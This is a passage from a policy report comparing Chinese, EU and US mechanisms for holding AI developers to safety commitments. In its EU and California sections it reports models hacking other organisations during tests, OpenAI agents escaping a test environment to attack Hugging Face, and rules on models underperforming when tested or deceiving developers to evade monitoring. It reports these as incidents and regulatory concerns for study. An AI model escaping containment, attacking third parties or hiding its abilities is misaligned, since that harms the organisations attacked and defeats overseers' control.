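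Technical standards turn general demands into tests that a company can pass or fail. TC260, the committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards, set up an AI safety working group in March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants it to anticipate frontier risks. According to Concordia AI, the committee's priorities for the year were more immediate and included agents, AI companions, guardrails and data protection. TC260 also publishes a broader AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the 2025 version refined the framework's risk categories and explored ways to grade them. A third version followed in 2026. CAICT has also started work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, which could give the first of the six commitments the detail it lacks.

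The state is also a customer and an investor. Ministries, local governments and state-owned companies buy AI systems. Official guidelines require centralised security management when government bodies deploy large models. In January 2025 the government announced an $8.2 billion AI investment fund. The commitments don't make contracts or funding conditional on compliance, but a company that hopes for a contract or funding has a reason to stay on good terms with the ministry.

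Voluntary texts from the alliance have also become law before. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry pledge which, according to Singer, formed the basis for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that took effect in 2022 and 2023. A signatory might therefore treat the 2024 commitments as advance notice of future duties and start preparing.

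### Which risks the pressure covers

Officials have used these powers mainly against harms that are already visible, such as banned political content, fraud, breaches of privacy and harm to children. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a new regulation on AI companions that requires parental consent for users under 14. Binding rules address severe risks from frontier models much less. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI but no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar whose views ChinAI summarises, says that the rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reporting to the government.

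Officials can move fast once a risk becomes prominent. When OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, spread through China in early 2026, three government bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, issued warnings within about two months. But they were responding to a product that people were already using, whereas a safety threshold is supposed to take effect before release.

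This uneven attention affects how companies spend money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspension would cost a company ¥300 million. If the company thinks careless handling of political content carries a 50% risk of suspension, it will spend up to ¥150 million to prevent that. If it thinks skipping a test for biological dangers carries a 2% risk, it will spend up to ¥6 million on the test. The penalty is the same, but the regulator is watching for only one of the failures.

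A model can pass the content tests required for registration and still be dangerous. The technical standard for registration lists 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination, infringement of privacy and breaches of commercial ethics. The company must sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. Suppose a company adds filters to a coding assistant, scores 97% on both tests and registers the service. A user with no training then asks for a program that spreads through a network and locks every file, and the assistant writes one that works. The company could still pass the tests because the 31 risks do not include a model's ability to help a beginner attack a network.

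The company in this example is hypothetical, but CAICT has measured a similar gap. Its first results for 2026 cover AI agents that run on phones and other devices. Concordia AI reports that these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

The rules also do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a developer could train a dangerous system and use it internally without registering it.

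### What state backing does for credibility

Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the commitments particular weight, because industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities. A Chinese company that embarrassed the industry ministry would still depend on it for years, whereas the White House commitments lost their official backers when the administration changed. Officials can also demand information that a company would never publish, so they may detect a breach that outsiders would miss. The chance of detection and the possible sanction in the incentive condition could therefore both be higher than in the United States.

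Sceptics reply that a signature under such pressure is weak evidence of a company's intentions. Suppose half of all AI developers take severe risks seriously. If 95% of these and 90% of the others would sign when a ministry's think tank asks, a signature raises the probability that a company is serious from 50% to 51%. If only 40% of the others would sign, the probability rises to 70%. Moonshot did not sign, which suggests that a leading developer can stay out, unless CAICT never invited it.

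These arguments are partly about different things, since a company that signed out of obedience may still keep its commitments if officials enforce them. The sceptics' point matters most where officials are not paying attention, which so far has included most severe risks. State backing is therefore a fairly good reason to expect signatories to protect data and filter content, much of which the law requires anyway, but a weaker reason to expect them to delay a profitable model because it might help someone make a weapon.

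Foreigners also find it hard to verify what Chinese companies do. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, acknowledges that a pledge without external verification offers Washington little reassurance, however sincere. But Dong, who works at Tsinghua University, makes a similar complaint about the United States, where developers help judge their own models and give outsiders selective access. She proposes that third parties run tests that others can repeat, and that systems keep tamper-evident records of what a model did. Cryptography could then confirm some facts about a model without revealing its weights.

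Chinese developers are in one respect easier to check than their American rivals, because many publish their model weights. Anyone with enough computing power can test whether a published model refuses to write malware. Outsiders still can't see what the company tested before release, what it found or whether it considered delaying the release. Publishing weights also makes some promises harder to keep, since users can train the safeguards away.

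The state's own interest in safety commitments may not last. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment judged that the leadership's immediate priority was to promote AI for economic growth. Policy can also change within months. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Chinese developers said the government was not pressing them to stop publishing their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), despite public reports that it was considering export restrictions. By the end of October, China had new export controls on AI. In Concordia AI's view, the controls did not mean the end of open models, but developers had evidently not known they were coming.

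Changing priorities can also help safety, as when CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark three months after ranking it fairly low. But a Chinese promise depends more heavily on the state than an American one, so it has less support if officials lose interest. Foreign opinion may provide some support. The Chinese preamble of July 2025 describes self-regulation as essential for winning the trust of society, while the official English version refers instead to "the international community". State media have also publicised foreign recognition of the commitments, with China Daily reporting that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had highlighted them. But foreign readers can penalise only the breaches they hear about.

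### Evidence that would separate the two views

If state backing creates serious consequences for companies that break their commitments, outsiders should eventually see different events than they would if companies had signed only to please officials.

| Situation | State backing makes the promise binding | Signing mostly shows obedience |
|---|---|---|
| A signatory finds a severe risk just before launch | It delays the launch, even though the model has passed its content tests | It launches on time unless officials object |
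| A company skips a promised safety test but breaks no content rule | Officials summon it or demand a correction | Nothing happens until the model causes public harm |
| CAICT retests models that it rated high-risk | Signatories' models improve more than those of similar companies that did not sign | Both groups improve equally, or neither does |
| A signatory offers a model only abroad | It keeps the same safeguards against severe misuse | It drops safeguards that Chinese regulators do not check |

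CAICT could provide some of this evidence fairly easily. It could name the models in its results, test Moonshot's models alongside the signatories', and repeat the same tests each year without telling companies when. The 15 coding models all came from signatories, so their scores can't show whether signing made a difference. Only the ministry or the CAC could provide evidence of enforcement, by disclosing that it had confronted a company over a severe risk rather than forbidden content.

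The staged release of GLM-5.3 might illustrate the first situation in the table. Zhipu is a signatory, and a developer can lose customers by holding back part of a release. But a company may also release a model in stages because it is short of computing power or wants publicity. To tell whether the commitments influenced the decision, outsiders would need to know what Zhipu's tests found, what it would have done if the results had been worse, and whether an official asked it to wait.

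## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Outsiders can't find out what Zhipu's pre-release tests of GLM-5.3 showed. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand this kind of information from developers about their most capable models, test the models itself and fine companies that break the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

Under the EU's system of co-regulation, the AI Act sets the duties and a code of practice explains how to meet them. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

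### A short law and a longer code

The Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Every company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market (a "provider") must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones, to evaluate the models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

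A duty to "evaluate" a model is nearly as vague as a promise of "external testing", so the code supplies the detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for those covered by Article 55. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Deloitte (2025) reports that more than 1,400 stakeholders were consulted on the whole code and blames disagreements among them for a two-month delay.

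The participants knew that, under Article 56 of the Act, the Commission could write common rules itself if there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025. In Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model, a company must guess whether a legislature will act, but here the EU had already passed the Act and the companies were bargaining only over the details.

### What signing changes in law

The legal effect of signing is narrower than many summaries suggest. Article 55(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, gives a provider three routes:

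| Route | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Follow the code | The provider "may rely on" it to demonstrate compliance, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard |
| Comply with a European harmonised standard | The law presumes that the provider complies, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| Do neither | The provider must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses |

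Complying with a harmonised standard creates a presumption that a provider meets the Act's requirements, but following the code does not. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, wrongly claims that regulators "will assume" that a provider following the code meets them. When the Commission suspects a company of testing a model too lightly, it must start by presuming that the tests were lawful if the company complied with a harmonised standard on testing. If the company followed the code instead, it can offer this as evidence, but the Commission can still find the evidence insufficient. Signing the code therefore gives no immunity, and a company that signs but then ignores it does not have even this evidence.

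Adhering to the code brings some practical advantages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that enforcement for companies that adhere will focus on whether they are keeping to the code, so they know roughly what officials will ask. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter.

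The Act originally let the Commission give the code a stronger status by approving it and granting it "general validity" throughout the EU (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 117*). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, replaced that provision in July 2026, and the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The amendments did not change Article 55, which still mentions an "approved" code.

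### One model, from framework to incident report

Suppose a signatory is training a coding model that, halfway through training, begins to find security flaws in ordinary business software. This hypothetical example follows the steps in the safety chapter.

Like the Seoul commitments, the code requires the developer to have a safety framework, but it prescribes much of what the framework must contain, including when in training the developer will run tests and how it will decide which risks are acceptable. The developer must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and review the framework at least once a year. Complying in substance takes more than a document with all the required headings, because engineers who reach a testing point have to run the test even when they are behind schedule.

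When identifying risks, every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and develop scenarios in which the harm could happen. A developer could copy the four risks from the code and add a stock paragraph on each. A serious assessment of cyber offence would start from the software flaws the model has already found, and ask who might exploit them and how quickly the software's makers could fix them.

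The code requires developers to evaluate models with state-of-the-art tests that draw out their full abilities and allow for the possibility that they perform worse when being tested. Running a public benchmark once on the default settings would give a developer a score to report, but it would reveal much less than giving the model hacking tools, plenty of time and repeated attempts, as a determined attacker would, and also testing a version without safeguards.

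To decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, the developer defines risk tiers by measurable capabilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It promises to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. The Seoul commitments contain a similar duty to halt, but under the code an authority with legal powers can question the developer's decision. The developer still chooses the tiers, so it could set one just above its model's score. Its decision is more credible if it fixed the tiers before it saw the results and is willing to delay the launch.

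**External evaluation.** Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code suggests that a public call lasting 20 business days is a sufficient search. A developer that offers poor pay and an impossible deadline might well get no applicants and still formally qualify for the exception. For the testing to be meaningful, evaluators need access close to that of the developer's own staff, and they need to finish while the developer can still fix what they find. The code also gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, so a two-day test will no longer be enough if the AI Office holds developers to that.

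By the day of release, the developer must send the AI Office a model report on the risks, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. It can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. Google's dispute with British parliamentarians arose partly because the Seoul text had no such deadline. The report goes to officials, and the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. A developer could submit 200 pages with the worst result in an appendix, but a report that served the purpose of the requirement would let an official retrace the decision to release the model and see what result would have changed it.

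If a model breaks into another company's servers, the code gives its developer five days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A brief notice on the last day meets the deadline. The duty's effect depends mostly on how well developers monitor their models, because the time limit starts only when the developer knows of the model's involvement, and a company that monitors badly may never miss a deadline.

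The last step came up in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. Both had told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did so because of the code or would have done so anyway.

### Who signed and who did not

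The European Commission publishes a list of signatories, which includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55 by its own methods. A company may prefer this if it has good methods, or if it expects the Commission not to have time to check them.

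xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. Its choice is surprising, since the safety chapter asks the most of a frontier developer. But signing that chapter is easier than carrying it out. METR's comparison of December 2025 found three things missing from xAI's published framework that the chapter requires, including conditions for halting development. Unless xAI gave the AI Office a fuller version in confidence, its framework fell short of what it had signed.

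Mistral signed the code but had published no safety framework by June 2026. It may have given one to the AI Office privately, or its models may fall outside the safety chapter. The public can't tell which, and that is a real drawback of a system in which the best evidence goes to officials.

### Too weak or too strong

Some critics consider the code too strict, while others object that successive drafts weakened it. The third draft, published in March 2025 and reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), would have required developers to assess the same four risks as the final code but largely let them decide whether to assess others, such as large-scale discrimination. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a code could not narrow a law that legislators had agreed on.

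The final text partly answers the critics, because signatories must now actively look for risks to fundamental rights. When the Commission began enforcement, it also named threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale risks that providers must address, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. But the developer decides whether a risk it has found is systemic, whereas it must always treat cyber offence as systemic. The critics also make the more general point that the companies that had to follow the code helped to write it, and had more staff to spare for four rounds of comments than most charities did.

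Meta objects that the code demands more than the Act does. External evaluation is the best example, because Article 55 requires providers to test their models but does not require outside evaluators. The code's defenders can reply that the Act's preamble mentions independent external testing "as appropriate", and that signing the code is voluntary.

The second reply is weaker than it looks, because officials will naturally compare a non-signatory's methods with the code. If they treat external evaluation as the normal way to comply, a company without it starts at a disadvantage. Japanese builders who followed voluntary guidelines because they needed water faced a similar problem. Unlike them, Meta can defend its alternative in a formal procedure and challenge the Commission's decision in court. The complaint would be strong if the Commission rejected a sound alternative merely because it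 differed from the code, but there is no known case of that yet.

### What the Commission can do

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

During the first year officials depended on companies' goodwill, much as American officials do when they test models by agreement. In June 2026, for example, the Commission agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, which Anthropic could still have refused at that point. The company also offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, pointed out that such access would be mandatory where necessary from August, as Pisonero Hernández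 reported for Agence Europe.

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how it may do so:

- Access can extend to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, and can go beyond what the developer's own employees have.
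- The Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do.
- When it appoints an outside expert, it considers whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.
- In an emergency it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings.
- A company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years to impose a fine.

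The rules on logging and on experts address weaknesses in testing that developers arrange themselves. A developer that can watch the testers learns which questions to prepare for, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% figure in some press reports applies to banned uses of AI. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If keeping a promise would cost the company €30 million, a 5% chance of the maximum fine would make keeping it worthwhile, even if breaking it lost the company no goodwill. But the Commission has to set fines in proportion to the breach. If the company expects to pay a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a fine has to be 50%. The Commission's power to restrict a model may worry the company more, since losing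 European customers for three months could cost more than the fine.

Enforcement also requires staff. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) said the office was adding 38 more. A tool for whistleblowers may help more than another dozen officials would, because an employee already knows which test the company skipped.

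### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One set, sent to developers of advanced models, covered security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

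Although the documents were headed "Simple request for information", the Commission can fine a provider that fails to answer a request about its models or gives a misleading answer. A company can ignore a simple request about an AI system, such as a chatbot built on a model, but those requests come under a different article.

The second set is evidence of how providers behaved during the year of voluntary cooperation. Dozens of companies had not published a summary, even though the Commission had supplied a template. This suggests that some providers waited for enforcement before doing even the paperwork their duties required. Others may have thought they had until 2027 to publish summaries for their older models.

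Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

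In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the code, over the summer's hacking incidents. According to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, officials wanted to know whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

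The investigation may depend on whether the Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents because the models escaped during tests. If they are right, the Commission could fine a company for inadequate safeguards on a marketed model but not for inadequate safeguards during pre-market testing, even if the testing caused more damage.

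The Commission could answer that the exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it would not obviously cover further tests of a model that customers were already using. It could also cite its guidelines of July 2025, which treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and so would bring the earlier tests within the duty to manage systemic risk. A court might not accept the second argument, because guidelines can't override the exemption in the Act.

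The code covers development as well as release, so OpenAI and Anthropic promised to manage these risks whatever the courts decide about the exemption. But the fines are for breaches of the Act. If the Act doesn't cover development, that part of the code has a better-informed audience than the Seoul commitments but is just as voluntary.

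## How consumer law and California's SB 53 make published promises enforceable

The EU can fine a developer because the AI Act imposes duties on it. The United States has no comparable federal law, so officials who want to penalise a developer for breaking a safety promise need another law that covers the promise. One candidate is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in almost every kind of business. Another is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

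### When a broken promise deceives customers

Under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement of 1983, a company's statement, action or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

If a developer's website says "we test every frontier model before release" and the company then releases a model without testing it, the claim is false. A reasonable customer would believe it, having no way to check. The claim is probably also material, since the FTC normally presumes that express claims matter to buyers, and a hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' records might well have chosen a different one if it had known the model was untested. The case would be harder to make if the wording were vaguer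 or the company had come closer to doing what it said.

| What the company wrote | What it did | Strength of a deception case |
|---|---|---|
| "We test every frontier model before release" | Released one untested | Strong |
| "We test every frontier model before release" | Ran a two-day test after fixing the launch date | Uncertain, because it depends on what customers understand by "test" |
| "We aim to test our models rigorously" | Released one untested | Weak, unless the company never had that aim |
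| "Safety is at the heart of our work" | Released one untested | Very weak, because no fact could show the sentence to be false |

A company's lawyers can read this table as easily as the FTC's can, and they usually review the website.

Privacy cases show that the FTC can act on a published promise when its wording is definite enough. Google's privacy policy promised to ask users before using their information for a new purpose. In 2010 the company launched Buzz, a social network that drew on people's Gmail contacts, and the FTC charged that it had not asked them properly. Google settled in 2011. It paid no fine, but it had to set up a privacy programme and have independent assessors review it every two years for 20 years. In 2012 the FTC accused Google of breaching that settlement by telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies, and then tracking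 them. This time Google paid $22.5 million, or about four hours' revenue.

Google paid nothing the first time because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It can obtain an order and later seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. The FTC also lost its quickest route through the courts to get customers' money back in 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.

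F in the incentive condition is therefore close to zero for an AI developer caught in its first false claim about testing, and the company mainly risks its reputation. An order like Google's could still help by specifying which tests the company must run and appointing an outside assessor. This would make a loose promise precise and raise the chance of detecting the next breach.

Deception law protects people who relied on what a company said, but the victims of an AI accident may have had no dealings with the developer. The ban on unfair practices may reach further, because it applies whether or not the company promised anything. It covers conduct that causes substantial injury if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and no benefit outweighs it. The FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data, as The News International's *OpenAI,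 Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September 2026 that developers should be liable for harm when their cybersecurity tests lead to real hacks.

### The FTC investigation of 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A senior official said the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The day before, leading developers had signed the White House accord, which President Trump described as "morally" binding.

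Two weeks later, on 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. With these, the FTC can compare what a company told customers with what its engineers were doing, which outsiders scoring public documents can't do. The agency also planned to question senior executives and to send demands to other AI organisations.

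These demands are the latest reported step. They gather evidence and may not lead to a lawsuit. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC confirmed the investigation but did not say whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so the outcome may depend partly on the administration's other dealings with the companies.

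### What SB 53 requires

California's law applies whether or not customers were misled. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

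SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

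The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the internal use of models. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

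The law lets each company decide what to promise. Suppose that one developer's framework promises four weeks of external testing, and another's promises external testing "where we judge it useful". The first developer breaks the law if it gives its testers only three weeks, while the second complies even if it does no external testing, as long as it judges that testing would not be useful.

The law protects employees who report a danger or a violation, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who learns that colleagues skipped a test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A developer may not retaliate against covered employees for going to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for their reports and give each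 person who uses it monthly updates. If a covered employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026, in the most prominent AI safety incident since the law took effect, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California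 to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it violates its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. The law does not define what counts as one violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer, rival or watchdog that spots a breach can only complain. The EU's maximum fine for a large developer can be hundreds of times higher.

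### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning that it might help people do significant harm. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, pointed out that the framework required safeguards to stop models with this rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

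OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that its internal experts agreed the model lacked it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model.

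The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI itself had said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

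If the Attorney General sued, a judge would first have to decide what the framework meant. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. An honest misreading would therefore not be a defense, though OpenAI could still win by showing that its reading was correct. The judge would then have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, using tests that OpenAI designed and largely controls. The state would find autonomy harder to prove than a missed deadline.

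OpenAI's position would be stronger if it had published the clarification in January. By the time it did, it knew which model the clarification would excuse. But the sceptics rely on public documents, which can't show what safeguards OpenAI was using internally.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials rejected the complaint, are still considering it or never looked into it.

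In September the Midas Project made a simpler accusation. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the four risks that the EU's code singles out, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

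This dispute needs less expert judgement than the one in February, because anyone can check whether OpenAI published the tiers. OpenAI could reply that it assigned them without publishing them, but SB 53 also requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework and their results. The reply would be weakest on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess.

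### California sues under older laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 might still play a part.

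Much of the complaint concerns a promise OpenAI allegedly made to the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. However, the complaint alleges that over several weeks the company missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

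California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to technical and independent reports it has published, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

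California's older Unfair Competition Law may be more powerful than SB 53. Its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Unlike the FTC, California can seek penalties for a first offence. Under the older law, it has to show that OpenAI said something misleading or acted unfairly, whereas under SB 53 it would only have to compare the company's conduct with its framework.

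### Whether such laws reward smaller promises

A company that can be punished only for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are easy to follow. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer that commits to four weeks of testing takes on a legal risk that a rival with a vaguer commitment avoids, and its lawyers may ask what the company gets in return.

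SB 53's fine alone is too small to have much influence on whether a company keeps a promise or deletes it. In the earlier example of a $30 million launch delay, with a 10% chance of detection, the maximum fine adds only $100,000 to the company's expected loss. The law's whistleblower channels and published assessments could matter more, because they raise the chance of detection. But a higher chance of detection also makes deleting the promise more attractive. So does the prospect of larger penalties under consumer law, since a specific promise is the best evidence a state could have.

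Some developments since SB 53 fit the objection. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI has defended a narrow reading of its text. But Anthropic gave other reasons for its change, and OpenAI had already loosened its framework before SB 53 passed. Companies seem to have had enough reasons to weaken their promises without the law.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is evidence on the other side. It added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks that the company promised to assess, when any promise it published would bind it in California. The EU's code requires signatories to consider both risks, which may be why OpenAI added them. SB 53 lets a company choose its own standard, but a company that writes one document for both jurisdictions has to meet the EU's minimum, and California can then penalise it for not following that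 document. The two laws are therefore stronger together than either is alone, provided that California enforces what the document says.

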